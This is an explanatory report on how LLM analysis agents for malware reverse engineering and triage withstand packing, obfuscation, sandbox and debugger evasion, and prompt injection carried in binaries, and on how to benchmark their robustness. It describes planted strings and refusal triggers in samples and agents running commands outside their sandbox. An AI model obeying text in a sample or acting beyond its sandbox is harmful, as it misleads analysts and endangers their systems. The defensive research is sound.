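# How well LLM agents for reverse engineering and malware triage withstand anti-forensic and anti-analysis techniques

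## What does an analysis agent do, and where can a hostile file interfere?

Reverse engineering means finding out what a program does from its compiled form, without the source code. Security teams do this to files they suspect are malware. Suspicious files far outnumber the people who can reverse-engineer them, so most get only triage, a first sorting into harmless, malicious or needing more work. Large language models (LLMs) now do some of the reverse engineering and some of the triage. An analysis agent is an LLM that examines a program by calling tools in a loop and then reports what it found.

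Analysts call the file they are studying the sample, and its author may not want anyone to understand it. Malware authors have long used anti-analysis techniques, which are measures built into a program to hinder the people and tools that study it. They also use anti-forensics to destroy, hide or falsify the evidence an investigator would need, or to keep it from being created. Since 2025, some have added text meant for the model. How well these methods work depends on what the agent can see of the program, which is much less than the programmer saw.

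### From source code to binary and part of the way back

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, with names for variables and functions, comments, and types that state what kind of value each variable holds. A compiler translates this into machine code, the numeric instructions a processor executes, and the resulting file is called a binary. The processor doesn't need names or comments, so few of them survive. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026), a review of 405 studies, lists the other losses. Much of the type information disappears, loops and conditions become jumps from one address to another, and a data structure may leave only memory accesses at certain offsets. The compiler may also optimise the program to run faster, which further obscures the original structure, for instance by copying a small function's body into every place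 that calls it.

No tool can simply reverse compilation. *DIRE* (2019), a paper on recovering variable names, gives an example of two C loops that are written differently but compile to identical assembly code, so nobody can tell from the binary alone which one the programmer wrote. *SoK* (Kohli, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of LLM-based methods for recovering source code, therefore describes a more modest goal of producing code that behaves like the original and that a person can read.

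A disassembler first turns the bytes into assembly language, roughly one line per machine instruction. A decompiler then "lifts" the assembly into a notation that does not depend on the processor, traces how data and control move through the program, uses heuristics to infer types and structure, and prints approximate source code that looks like C. The best-known decompilers are Hex-Rays, which works inside the disassembler IDA Pro, and the open-source Ghidra. Their output stays close to what the machine code does but is hard to read. Functions have names like "sub_" followed by an address, variables are called v15 or v28, and the code jumps from place to place. Kohli and colleagues add that heavy optimisation or obfuscation (rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand) can make decompilers fail.

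A language model can rewrite such output into readable code with sensible names, but Kohli and colleagues warn that the rewrite may subtly change what the code does. An agent that relies on the rewrite may then be analyzing a slightly different program.

Everything so far is static analysis, the study of a program without running it. Dynamic analysis means running or emulating the program and watching what it does. A debugger can pause the program at chosen points, step through it one instruction at a time and display its memory. A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a suspicious program and recording what it does, such as which files it writes and which servers it contacts.

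Static analysis can miss information that a program produces only while running. In G DATA's *Use of LLMs for Malware Analysis* (2026), an analyst at the German antivirus company describes giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 an Office document containing an exploit. The model correctly judged the file malicious and found the code that the exploit runs. When asked for the web address of the next stage, it searched all the extracted files for anything resembling an address and found nothing, because the code assembles the address only when it runs. After the analyst directed it to emulate the code, it found the address immediately. Dynamic analysis, however, reveals only what the program did on that run and on that machine. *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) found no agent that relied on dynamic analysis alone.

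### The loop

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes the output (for instance, by calling a function the model has selected), and puts the result into the next prompt. In a walkthrough of such an agent, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, connected a model to IDA Pro through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for offering tools to models, and gave the model a small, old piece of malware with about 37 functions.

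The run begins when the analyst asks the model to start at the entry point, follow the calls, rename functions according to what they do, write a report and judge whether the file is malicious. (The researchers did not mention that the file was malware, because a model given this information labelled every function malicious.) The client software combines the request with general instructions and a description of every available tool, and sends them to the model as a single prompt. The model responds with a tool call, such as a call to decompile a certain function. The software carries out the call in IDA Pro and adds the output to the prompt. The model may infer from the output that the function contacts a server, and then test this by, for example, decompiling the function that prepares the message. The cycle repeats until the model writes its report or uses up its budget of turns, tokens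 (the word fragments that make up a model's input and output), time or money.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, this request took 18 minutes, 161 tasks and $2.91, and covered 13 functions. A later request to name all the remaining functions took 328 tasks and $13.24. Prices and models have changed since, but follow-up prompts are still expensive because they include the output of earlier calls. A smaller model on the researchers' own computer kept stopping after a dozen functions, as if it no longer had the request. Talos suspects that the prompt exceeded the model's context window and the software cut part of it off. The analyst's instructions and the sample's contents share that window, so a large enough sample can push the instructions out even if nobody designed it to.

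Inside the loop, the agent works in much the same order as a human analyst. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of where reverse-engineering agents get stuck, bases this order on observations of professionals. An analyst establishes the file's format, surveys its strings (stretches of readable text) and the system functions it uses, works out the control flow, recognises the central algorithm, and then states the conditions an input must meet. The study tests agents on puzzles in which the program conceals a secret "flag", so the agent learns at the end whether it was right. With malware, no computation can confirm a verdict of "malicious", as Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* notes, which leaves expert review as the only test. A mistaken hypothesis can therefore end up in the report.

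### One program in depth, or thousands in a day

Project Ire, a prototype that Microsoft announced in August 2025, analyzes one file at a time. Automated tools identify the file type and the areas worth examining. Other tools reconstruct the control-flow graph, which maps the possible paths of execution through the code. The model then calls tools to analyze the functions, and each result goes into a "chain of evidence" that a person can audit later. Before giving a verdict, the system can call a validator that checks the claims in the draft report against that chain.

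VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus engines, receives over two million samples a day. *Reversing at Scale* (Quintero, Bennett and Tarter, 2025) reports that fewer than 1% of new files got in-depth analysis, even in large operations. For compiled Apple programs, VirusTotal's Code Insight system first uses software to reduce each program to a summary of entry points, imported and exported functions, relevant strings and selected function summaries. The model then judges the summary in one call, without exploring the program itself. On 18 October 2025, the system processed all 9,981 new Apple binaries VirusTotal received.

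Other pipelines keep most files away from the model. Nextron Systems' *From 114,000 OSS Artifacts to 100 Analyst Reviews a Day* (2026) describes the company's own pipeline for scanning about 114,000 newly published software packages a day. Fixed rules that take little compute scan every package, and the pipeline passes only the flagged packages to the model.

These designs give a hostile author different openings. An in-depth agent can return to a function that looked innocent, but it bases many more decisions on what the sample displays, and it may be able to run code. A model that reads one pruned summary can do little harm, but it cannot go back to look at what the pruning removed. Strings are one of the main things the pruning keeps, and an author can change them with almost no effort. In a funnel, a file that triggers no rule never reaches the model.

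### What the attacker controls

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an attacker model that fits most of the work on this subject. The attacker controls the binary, and through it the content that tools such as Ghidra correctly extract, but not the tools, the analyst's instructions, the system's policies or the model's provider.

Radey and colleagues point out that a program's author who knows how a decompiler works can arrange instructions so that the decompiler hides part of what they do, without modifying the decompiler itself. Even a tool that makes no mistakes passes on whatever the author put in the file, and a single harmless string is enough to show this.

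One of Santos-Grueiro's examples is a program that contains the text "credential_dump_enabled". The compiler discarded the programmer's comments but kept this string because it is data that the program might use. A tool that lists strings prints it, and the decompiler prints it again in a line that assigns it to a variable. A script that prepares notes for the model then copies it into a field for hints about the program's capabilities. All three outputs are accurate, and all three go into the model's prompt, below the analyst's request. None of them is evidence that the program steals credentials, since it may contain no code that does so. Because they all repeat the same string, a model would be wrong to count them as three separate confirmations.

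If the string were a remark about how to carry out the analysis, it would take the same route to the same place. A trusted tool made the record, but the sample's author chose the words in it. Santos-Grueiro argues that a pipeline has to track these two facts separately.

Language models do not separate instructions from data by themselves. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database can keep the two apart, so that nothing a visitor types into a web form runs as a command. A language model receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. Developers can mark some of the text as data, and training can make a model prioritise the user's instructions, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the data. His example is a job applicant who hides a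 line in a CV telling the recruiter's scoring system to approve it.

A hostile file can interfere through indirect prompt injection, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction from its user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept, with web pages and emails as the main carriers. A binary can also carry such text, and an analysis agent has to read the binary closely to do its job.

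Models can also misattribute text when nobody is trying to deceive them. In the G DATA tests, the small model GPT 5.1-mini reported that the Office document contained a very suspicious web domain. The domain was the analysis tool's home page, which the tool lists at the top of its output. The larger GPT 5.1 later made the same mistake.

### Five ways an analysis can fail

An analysis ends in a *wrong conclusion* when the report states something false about the sample, whether in the verdict or in a detail. The same small model called the Office document clean because it contained no macros, but the document was dangerous for another reason. A verdict can also be wrong when the supporting facts are right. Quintero and colleagues report that Code Insight accurately described how a component of a commercial decompiler communicates, but wrongly judged the legitimate component malicious.

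A *missed behaviour* is something relevant that the program does but the report leaves out, even if every sentence in the report is true. The G DATA analyst's report would have had this fault if the analyst had accepted the empty result of the search for a web address. A missed behaviour often leads to a wrong verdict as well, but the two need separate names because a verdict of "malicious" can be correct even when the report omits the function that matters most to the victim.

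A *refusal* occurs when the model declines to start or continue the analysis. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and malware analysis involves a lot of material that resembles those requests. A sample's author can try to cause a refusal by adding a refusal trigger, which is text on a forbidden subject, to the file.

An agent has an *exhausted budget* when it reaches its limit on turns, tokens, time or money before it has an answer. Large programs can cause this even when they aren't designed to. Radey and colleagues expect program authors to start designing programs that waste as much of an agent's time as possible, and NIST lists injecting requests for slow background tasks as a known way to make a model unavailable.

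The remaining failure is an *unsafe action*, in which the agent uses its tools in a way that endangers the analyst's systems or data, such as running the sample outside the sandbox or sending case files to a stranger. The potential harm depends on which tools the agent has. Radey and colleagues found that one agent framework, EnIGMA+, lets the model pass any command to the debugger, and that another, HackSynth, executes shell commands without checking them. Isolation helps, but it can be incomplete. The G DATA analyst runs malware on a virtual machine cut off from the internet, but the model's client runs on a second machine that needs an internet connection, and the agent can send commands from there to the virtual machine.

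When an agent refuses a file or exhausts its budget, the log usually shows it, and someone can send the file to a human analyst. Wrong conclusions and missed behaviour are harder to notice, because the finished report looks like any other. A budget shortage is also hard to notice if the agent writes a report anyway, unless the report lists the functions the agent never opened.

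## Which techniques already hindered analysts before language models?

An author can cause these failures without knowing anything about language models. People were hiding evidence from investigators and code from analysts decades before language models were connected to disassemblers, and an agent that relies on the same tools meets the same obstacles. Research on anti-forensics covers anything an investigator might examine on a computer or network, while research on software protection covers what an author can build into a program.

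### Hiding, wiping and faking evidence

Harris (2006) complained that the field had no consensus view of anti-forensics, and proposed a standard definition and categories. The definition, as reported in *SoK: Understanding Anti-Forensics Concepts and Research Practices Across Forensic Subdomains* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026), covers any attempt to make evidence less available or less useful to a forensic investigation. Harris's categories are destroying evidence, hiding it, counterfeiting it and eliminating its sources. Eliminating a source prevents evidence from being created, as when an attacker starts a library computer from a read-only disc, works from the disc and then switches the computer off.

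Garfinkel's *Anti-Forensics* (2007) defines the term more loosely, as a growing collection of tools and techniques that "frustrate forensic tools, investigations and investigators". This includes wasting an examiner's time and casting doubt on a report, two goals that Garfinkel takes from earlier work by Liu and Brown. *Anti-forensics*, by Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), counts any interference with a scientifically valid investigation, even by tools not designed to interfere, such as a phone's built-in encryption. Other definitions require intent. The disagreement matters for malware because honest developers also use several of the techniques below, so finding one in a program does not establish the program's purpose.

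Conlan and colleagues build on four categories that Rogers proposed in 2006.

*Data hiding* means storing information where the investigator's tools don't search. Garfinkel's examples include data in disk blocks that the file system has marked as bad. The Coroner's Toolkit skipped such blocks, but its successor, The Sleuth Kit, reads them.

*Artefact wiping* destroys traces, most simply by overwriting a file. Overwriting is easy, but it is hard to know what to overwrite because a file system may keep pieces of a file elsewhere. Garfinkel cites a 2005 evaluation in which many commercial wiping tools left behind sensitive data and signs of which tool had run.

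*Trail obfuscation* misleads the investigator, for example by forging the source address of network traffic. It overlaps with wiping. Garfinkel treats changing a file's timestamps as a kind of overwriting, but false timestamps also mislead an investigator who builds a timeline from them.

*Attacks on forensic tools* exploit the software that reads the evidence. The archive 42.zip is only 43,374 bytes but contains many layers of archives, and a tool that tries to unpack them all fills its disk with terabytes of data. Garfinkel also mentions tools for reading Windows logs that would execute search patterns embedded in the log entries, an early case of a tool executing instructions contained in the evidence. A carefully written entry could make such a tool hang.

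Most of these weaknesses have ordinary fixes. Better decompression software handles the archive, and an administrator can send logs to a separate machine where the intruder cannot alter them.

Conlan and colleagues collected 308 anti-forensic tools through web searches and found 153 for data hiding, 113 for wiping, 38 for trail obfuscation and only 4 that attack forensic tools or processes. Since 127 of the 153 hiding tools encrypt data, the collection is largely a catalogue of privacy software, and it can't show how often criminals use these tools. By contrast, of the 123 papers that Schneider and colleagues reviewed, 42 studied falsified or manipulated data, 29 studied data hiding and 25 studied attacks on forensic tools or methods. Sixty-two of the papers concerned data storage and only four concerned malware, so the software protection literature is more useful for techniques inside programs.

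### Sorting techniques by what they do to the analyst

The forensic categories fit programs badly. Packing compresses or encrypts a program so that its real code appears only when it runs. Garfinkel classifies it as data hiding, while Conlan and colleagues classify it as an attack on forensic tools. All four tools they found in that category are packers.

*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* (Nishizaka, Fujiwara et al., 2026) instead sorts protections by effect. *Concealment* restricts access to information that the analysis needs. *Complication* leaves the information available but makes it laborious to understand. *Misdirection* supplies plausible but false cues. A technique can do more than one of these. For example, a program that behaves harmlessly when it detects a debugger both conceals its real behaviour and misleads the analyst.

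### Concealment

The mildest technique is stripping symbols, which developers of legitimate software also do routinely. A compiler can include a table of function and variable names in the binary, and the developer can remove it before release. The analyst then has to infer a function's purpose from its code. The names of the system functions it calls often survive and help with this, as do disassembler signatures that recognise common library code.

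An author can also encrypt a program's strings and have the program decrypt each one just before using it. A list of strings then shows gibberish, which hinders any triage system that relies on such lists. Analysts usually respond by finding the decryption routine and running or emulating it on every encrypted string. This works because the program normally carries its own key. If the key has to come from outside, the analyst may be unable to decrypt the strings. Garfinkel similarly notes that when a packed program requires a password, its protection can be as strong as the password and the encryption.

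Packing extends the idea to the code itself. *Generic Unpacking of Self-modifying, Aggressive, Packed Binary Programs* (2009) describes a packed program as starting with a small routine that unpacks the original code into memory and then jumps to the start of that code. A disassembler run on the packed file shows little beyond this routine. Analysts commonly let the program unpack itself and then copy the result out of memory, which they call dumping. Garfinkel describes a tool that did this automatically for one Unix packer, Burneye.

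Malware authors can hinder dumping by layering several packers or by having the program erase the header in memory that dumping tools use to locate its contents. Static analysis can still be useful on packed programs. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) cites a large study in which classifiers could separate packed malware from packed legitimate software, as long as the packers were not too novel and the training data represented them properly.

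Other concealment techniques target dynamic analysis. A debugger leaves traces in the processor's registers and in the memory of the program it controls, and Windows has a function that reports whether a debugger is present. A program that detects a debugger can exit or skip its malicious code. The analyst can patch the check out of the program or use a tool that makes it return a false result.

A program can also detect a debugger by reading the clock before and after a short piece of code. If someone paused the program in between, the gap is far too long. Radey and colleagues expect this check to be especially troublesome for agents, because a model takes time to decide on each step. An analyst can counter it by controlling the clock that the program reads.

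Malware detects sandboxes in a similar way. Most sandboxes are virtual machines, in which software imitates a computer's hardware imperfectly. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) lists signs that malware looks for, including telltale device names, a single processor, a small disk and a mouse pointer that never moves. Some malware waits before acting, because a sandbox runs each sample for only a few minutes.

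Analysts respond by faking the values the program checks, or by running it on a physical machine, which is harder to detect but harder to scale to thousands of samples. They can also run it in several environments and compare the results, since a program that behaves differently in one of them is probably checking its environment.

Some checks that malware makes of its environment can hinder analysts without being aimed at them. In *MALET & Katalina*, Attigah and Igbe (2026) found that Banshee, a password stealer for Apple computers, checks whether the system uses Russian, probably to avoid infecting Russian speakers. A sandbox set up in Russian might therefore record nothing of interest.

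### Complication

A function's branches and loops give it a recognisable shape. Control-flow flattening removes that shape by cutting the function into blocks, placing them side by side inside one large loop, and using a variable to select the next block. The blocks do the same work in the same order, but a diagram of the function looks like a hub with spokes.

To recover the order, the analyst has to follow the selecting variable. The analyst can record a run, but this reveals only the path that the run took. Symbolic execution instead treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which conditions lead to which block. It can cover many paths at once, but their number may grow until the calculation becomes impractical.

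Mixed Boolean-arithmetic expressions obscure individual calculations. They combine ordinary arithmetic with operations on single binary digits, as in this identity for whole numbers:

$$x + y = (x \oplus y) + 2\,(x \wedge y)$$

The symbol ⊕ (exclusive or) adds each pair of binary digits without carrying. The symbol ∧ (and) marks the places where both digits are 1, which are the places that produce a carry, and doubling moves each carry one place to the left. For 6 and 3 (110 and 011 in binary), the first part is 101, or 5, and the second is twice 010, or 4, so the sum is 9.

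This identity is easy to see through, but an obfuscator can apply such identities repeatedly until a single addition fills the screen. Software that simplifies algebra tends to fail on these expressions because the rules for arithmetic and binary logic don't combine neatly. Analysts therefore often treat the expression as a black box, calculate its value for many inputs, and search for a short formula that gives the same results. Matching results on the tested inputs don't prove that the two are always equal, so analysts may also use a solver to check, though it may run out of time on a large expression.

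Code virtualization usually takes the most work to undo. A tool translates part of the program into a private instruction set and adds an interpreter to run it. This is unrelated to the virtual machines used for sandboxes. The interpreter never restores the original machine code, so a memory dump contains only the interpreter and the private instructions, which no standard disassembler can read. The analyst has to study the interpreter, work out what each private instruction does, and then write a disassembler for them. Analysts can avoid this work by watching the program's calls to the operating system instead, which it still needs to open files or contact servers. Those calls may be enough to show what the program did during the run, but not what it would do under other conditions.

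Commercial tools called protectors, such as Themida and VMProtect, combine code virtualization with packing, encryption and checks for debuggers. The games industry buys them to prevent piracy, as Maffia and colleagues note, and malware authors also use them.

### Misdirection

Misdirection requires only something that looks like an answer, even when the code is simple and information is plentiful. Nishizaka and colleagues mention decoy functions that never run, fake success conditions, and function names that don't match what the functions do. One of their test puzzles contains a routine structured like the XTEA cipher but with constants that an expert would associate with other ciphers. Identifying algorithms by their constants is normally a sensible shortcut, but here it leads the analyst to the wrong cipher.

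The same kind of cue can mislead a forensic tool. Garfinkel describes a program that gave a text file the extension of an executable and began the file with the same two letters as every Windows executable. The forensic package EnCase classified files by those two signs. An examiner who excluded executables from a text search, as people did to save time, would not have searched that file.

To avoid being misled, analysts can check a cue against something its author would have found harder to fake. They can use a debugger to see whether a suspicious function ever runs, or give a supposed cipher a known input and compare the output with the published result. These checks are simple, but an analyst who already has a convincing answer may not doubt the cue enough to make them.

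### How common are these techniques in real malware?

Maffia and colleagues ran what was then the largest study of evasion, covering 183,340 Windows programs. Their tool, Pepper, recognises 53 techniques for evading dynamic analysis and counters many of them, so that a program does not stop at its first check before the others can be observed. They ran each program for five minutes. The shares below refer to programs that started successfully.

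| Dataset (Maffia and colleagues) | Programs that started | Used an evasive technique | Known packer | Known protector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Malware from 2016 | 17,094 | 32.0% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| Malware from 2017 | 18,367 | 32.0% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Malware from 2018 | 18,852 | 29.8% | 7.0% | 2.1% |
| Malware from 2019 | 17,173 | 35.8% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| Malware from 2020 | 18,306 | 40.4% | 6.2% | 2.8% |
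| One month's malware, chosen by family | 59,468 | 42.1% | 24.5% | 3.9% |
| Malware from targeted campaigns | 3,601 | 29.6% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Legitimate software | 4,905 | 8.4% | under 0.6% | under 0.6% |

Most samples used none of the evasive techniques that Pepper looks for, and the evasive ones typically used only one. Malware from targeted campaigns was no more evasive than the rest. Some samples used far more techniques, including samples from one family that used 34. A sample's family does not reliably indicate whether it is evasive. Of 679 families, 472 had at least one evasive member, but only 33 consisted entirely of evasive samples.

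Debugger checks became more common over the five years, while checks for virtual machines declined. Maffia and colleagues suggest that virtual machine checks declined because companies now run many of their servers on virtual machines, so malware that avoids them also avoids worthwhile victims. They report debugger checks in about 80% of recent samples and virtual machine checks in about 20%. These must be percentages of the evasive samples, since barely 40% of all samples used any evasive technique. The overall increase agrees with *A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (Galloro, Polino and colleagues, 2022), which found a slight rise of 12% in the prevalence of evasive malware over ten years, along with large shifts in the techniques.

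The packing figures are less certain. Maffia and colleagues identified packers by their signatures, so they missed every custom packer, and the true shares are probably higher. The share also depends heavily on the choice of samples, since it was 6.2% in one of the malware collections and 24.5% in another. *Generic Unpacking of Self-modifying, Aggressive, Packed Binary Programs* gives a figure of about 79%, but it takes this from other sources and counts obfuscated code as packed, so the lower figures don't show that packing has declined.

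The use of packers also varies by platform. Attigah and Igbe examined 44,804 malicious programs for Apple computers and found that only 610 (1.36%) were packed, all with the common free packer UPX. They found no Themida or VMProtect, but caution that their static methods may have missed something. Linux malware seems to lie in between, with UPX widely used and custom packers appearing occasionally.

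*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* warns against inferring malice from packing alone, because legitimate developers also pack programs to deter copying or make downloads smaller. In the Apple collection, only 6 of the 44,457 programs with no antivirus detections were packed. Packing was therefore a strong warning sign there, but that finding doesn't apply to Windows.

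Maffia and colleagues found that techniques listed as evasive often have ordinary uses. They took 10,000 samples that used suspected evasive techniques and ran each one twice, once with Pepper's countermeasure and once without it or with false data. A program that was checking for an analyst should behave differently in the two runs. For four of the most common techniques, including reading the mouse position and counting the processors, the behaviour was the same in about 92% of cases. Programs also read the mouse position to place a menu and count processors to divide up work. One Microsoft compiler inserts an instruction often associated with virtual machine detection into the programs it builds. The researchers dropped all four techniques from their counts. For three debugger checks, by contrast, the behaviour stayed the same in only 4% of cases. An analyst or agent that treats every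 known evasion technique as evidence of evasion will wrongly flag a lot of ordinary software.

### Why perfect obfuscation is impossible and delay is not

Every technique above has a known response. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can completely prevent analysis for every program.

The proof's standard for perfect obfuscation is the "virtual black box", which requires that no one can efficiently work out anything from the obfuscated code that they could not also learn by feeding the program inputs and reading its outputs. The proof constructs programs that cannot be obfuscated to this standard.

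Suppose program C outputs 0 for every input except one long random number, α, for which it outputs another long random number, β. A second program, D, takes a program as input, runs it on α and reports whether the result is β. Someone who can only query C and D can't distinguish C from a program that always outputs 0, because they have practically no chance of guessing α and have no code for C to give to D. Anyone who has C's code can give it to D, which will report a match for C but not for the program that always outputs 0. Scrambling C's code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled version has to behave the same way. The full proof combines the two programs into one and deals with limits on the size of D's input.

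The theorem shows only that some specially constructed programs always reveal something, and it provides no general method for undoing obfuscation. The paper also proposed a weaker standard that the proof does not rule out, under which nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was obfuscated. "Efficiently" refers to how the work grows as the secrets get longer, not to whether a particular analysis takes an hour or a month.

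Delaying analysis by a month can be enough for a malware author. By then the campaign may be over and the servers offline, so even a fully unpacked sample may no longer fetch its next stage. Analysts and agents also stop when they run out of time or money, so an obfuscator that multiplies the work of analyzing each function can defeat a particular analysis while falling far short of the standard that Barak and colleagues ruled out.

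## How can an agent's robustness be measured?

To measure how well an agent withstands a protection, researchers need to test it on clean and protected versions of the same programs. A smaller drop in performance means a more robust agent. For example, an agent that solves 80 of 100 clean programs and 60 of their protected versions has dropped 20 percentage points.

An overall score can't show how robust an agent is. Suppose two agents each solve half of a benchmark in which half the programs are protected against analysis. One may solve half of each kind, while the other solves every unprotected program and no protected ones.

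Comparing protected programs with unrelated unprotected ones is not enough to measure robustness either, because the two groups may differ in other ways. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) tested malware triage by eight models on 600 Windows programs. Programs inside a packer, protector or installer made up 31% of the set, but 44% of the missed malware and 44% of the false alarms. The wrapping may have caused the extra errors, but so may other differences between the wrapped and unwrapped programs.

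In a matched pair, two versions of a program are built from the same source code with the same compiler settings, and they do the same thing. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) use such pairs in their SRE-Bench benchmark, described in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*. Santos-Grueiro, who studies misleading text, adds a control version with harmless text in similar places, because any added text might change what a model does.

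Evaluations have to report an agent's score on clean programs alongside the points it loses when anti-analysis techniques are applied. An agent that solves only 5 of 100 clean programs can't lose more than 5 points, however fragile it is.

### Several attempts at the same program

An agent may solve a program on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

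$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.70, all four of four attempts fail with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081, so pass@4 is about 99.2%.

That figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. A grader can do this for a puzzle with a secret flag, but an analyst with four conflicting reports on a piece of malware has no grader, and a report picked at random is still right only 70% of the time. Taking the most common answer may help, but *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that if the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts make that answer more likely to be chosen. In tests that Spence and colleagues ran without safeguards or budget limits, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra had a pass@4 of 99.2%, but it produced both correct and incorrect submissions for 69 of the 262 binaries, and nobody tested whether it could choose between them.

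Pass@k can also hide a loss of robustness. If a protection cuts the success rate of single attempts from 95% to 70%, pass@4 falls by less than one percentage point under the same assumptions. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. At a success rate of 70%, pass^4 is 24%.

Tasks differ in difficulty, so the formula fails for an average success rate. If an agent always solves 70% of the programs and never solves the rest, its pass@1 and pass@4 are both 70%. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports one agent with a pass@1 of 34.4% on 500 software repair tasks. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, its pass@5 would have been about 88% and its pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values were 52.9% and 15.5%.

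Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results. If c of N attempts at a task succeeded, the estimate is the chance that a random selection of k of those attempts contains a success:

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If k = 4 and three of ten attempts succeed, 35 of the 210 possible selections of four attempts contain only failures, so the estimate is 83%.

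Attempts at one task can also depend on each other, for example if they share a server fault. In the logs that Bay and Yearick examined, this dependence was close to zero, and differences between problems mattered far more. A decoy that reliably fools a model would be one such difference, because it would make one program hard on every attempt.

Many studies run each task only once. Bjarnason and colleagues ran their agents ten times on every task, and single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not remove the variation. In malware triage, Sava and colleagues ran one model three times on 200 files, and the runs agreed on 91% of verdicts. If an agent is run once on clean programs and once on protected ones, a score three points lower on the protected programs may therefore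 be due to chance.

More runs reduce this noise, but they don't add programs. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 points for performance on the wider population of tasks. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too low. Similarly, SRE-Bench's 262 binaries are not 262 independent tests, because they come from only 19 programs.

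### Why rare malware changes the picture

Triage needs different measures because most incoming files are harmless. Suppose 10,000 files arrive, 1% of them malicious, and an agent detects 90% of the malware and raises false alarms on 2% of the harmless files. It catches 90 malicious files, misses 10 and raises 198 false alarms. If evasion then cuts detection to 60%, the agent misses 40.

| Illustrative case, 10,000 files | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Correct verdicts | Share of alarms that are malware |
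|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% malicious, no evasion | 90 | 10 | 198 | 97.9% | 31% |
| 1% malicious, with evasion | 60 | 40 | 198 | 97.6% | 23% |
| 50% malicious, no evasion | 4,500 | 500 | 100 | 94.0% | 98% |

Evasion quadruples the number of malware files the agent misses but lowers the share of correct verdicts by only 0.3 points, because most of the files are harmless. The last row shows that a test set that is half malware overstates how reliable an agent's alarms are. Almost all of them are correct in the test, but at the same error rates most would be wrong in practice, where malware is rarer.

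Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds that researchers are still unclear about how low a false alarm rate has to be. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of malware caught), but warns that both can mislead if the test set contains too much malware. Half of the files in Sava and colleagues' test set were malware. Their best model flagged or escalated 77% of the malware and cleared 94% of the harmless files. If only 1% of files were malware, those rates would send an analyst about eight harmless files for every malicious one.

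Another approach is to count the attacks a system finds before it raises more false alarms than analysts can handle. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) ranks security alerts by score and sets this limit at ten false alarms a day. In its simulated company network, one set of fixed rules found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the rules found only 1%. A language model that reviewed alerts removed 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks. The study tested alerts rather than files, but a malware triage agent can also dismiss real malware along with false alarms, so a report of fewer false alarms should include the number of misses.

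A robustness test for triage also needs protected versions of harmless programs. If the testers pack only the malware, an agent can get a perfect score by flagging every packed file.

### Where agents stall

A drop in the success rate doesn't show which part of the analysis failed. To find this out, Benkraouda and colleagues built Reveree, which scores the record of an agent's work in eight stages, from identifying the file to submitting the flag. Rules check the stages that leave traces in the tool calls, such as building a solver (a script that works out the required input). A language model judges the stages that require understanding. It doesn't see whether the agent succeeded, and it must quote a specific step as evidence.

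The researchers gave nine Claude and GPT-5 models 88 puzzles, 27 from picoCTF, a competition for high school students, and 61 from the harder NYU-CTF collection. All the models used the same agent software. Four of them also ran with all four prompting strategies:

- the software's standard prompt;
- a "ledger" of established facts and open hypotheses;
- ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls;
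- Reflexion, in which the model criticises a failed attempt before trying again.

With the standard prompt, the models solved between 44.7% and 62.4% of the puzzles, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most. The Codex model solved the fewest but completed the most stages on average, which the success rate alone would not show. Larger and newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5 nano solved slightly more than the full GPT-5, but each model had only one attempt per puzzle, so small differences in this ranking mean little.

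The choice of prompting strategy made little difference on picoCTF, where the four strategies' averages were within 2.8 points of each other. On NYU-CTF, ReAct raised GPT-5.4's score from 33.9% to 45.8%, while the ledger lowered it to 27.1%. The strategies mostly solved the same puzzles, and all four solved 72% of the cases that any of them solved.

The next table shows how often successful and failed runs on NYU-CTF reached each stage. A run could skip stages.

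| Stage | Solved runs | Unsolved runs |
|---|---:|---:|
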